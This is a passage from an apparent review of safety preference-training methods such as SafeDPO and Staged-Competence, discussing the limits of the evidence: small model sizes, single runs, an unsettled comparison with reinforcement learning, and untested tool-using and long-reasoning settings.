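The models in these experiments are small. Kim and colleagues tested SafeDPO on models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, but collected human ratings only for a 7B model. Kumar and colleagues' models had 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, the B-DPO models had about 7 billion, and Falcon had 11 billion.

Results can depend on model size. When Kumar and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, the advantage of Staged-Competence over ordinary DPO grew from 1.6 points at 1.7B parameters to 13 at 4B and 29 at 8B, mostly because ordinary DPO produced less safe models at larger sizes. Each figure comes from a single run, and the trend may not continue in larger models.

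The comparison with reinforcement learning is also unsettled. Across three random seeds, Kim and colleagues found that Safe RLHF had a higher average cost than SafeDPO (−2.66 compared with −6.23) and varied about five times as much between runs. They had reduced Safe RLHF's batch size to fit in memory, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found PPO much safer than a single round of DPO.

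These experiments covered the text of a model's replies, but not how agents behave when they use tools or whether long reasoning before a reply changes the effect of safety training. Tool use and long reasoning could both make pairwise training harder. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its reply, and if training includes them in the log-ratio, the gap between the two responses can widen because of differences in reasoning unrelated to safety. An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless, so labelling single responses could miss it.
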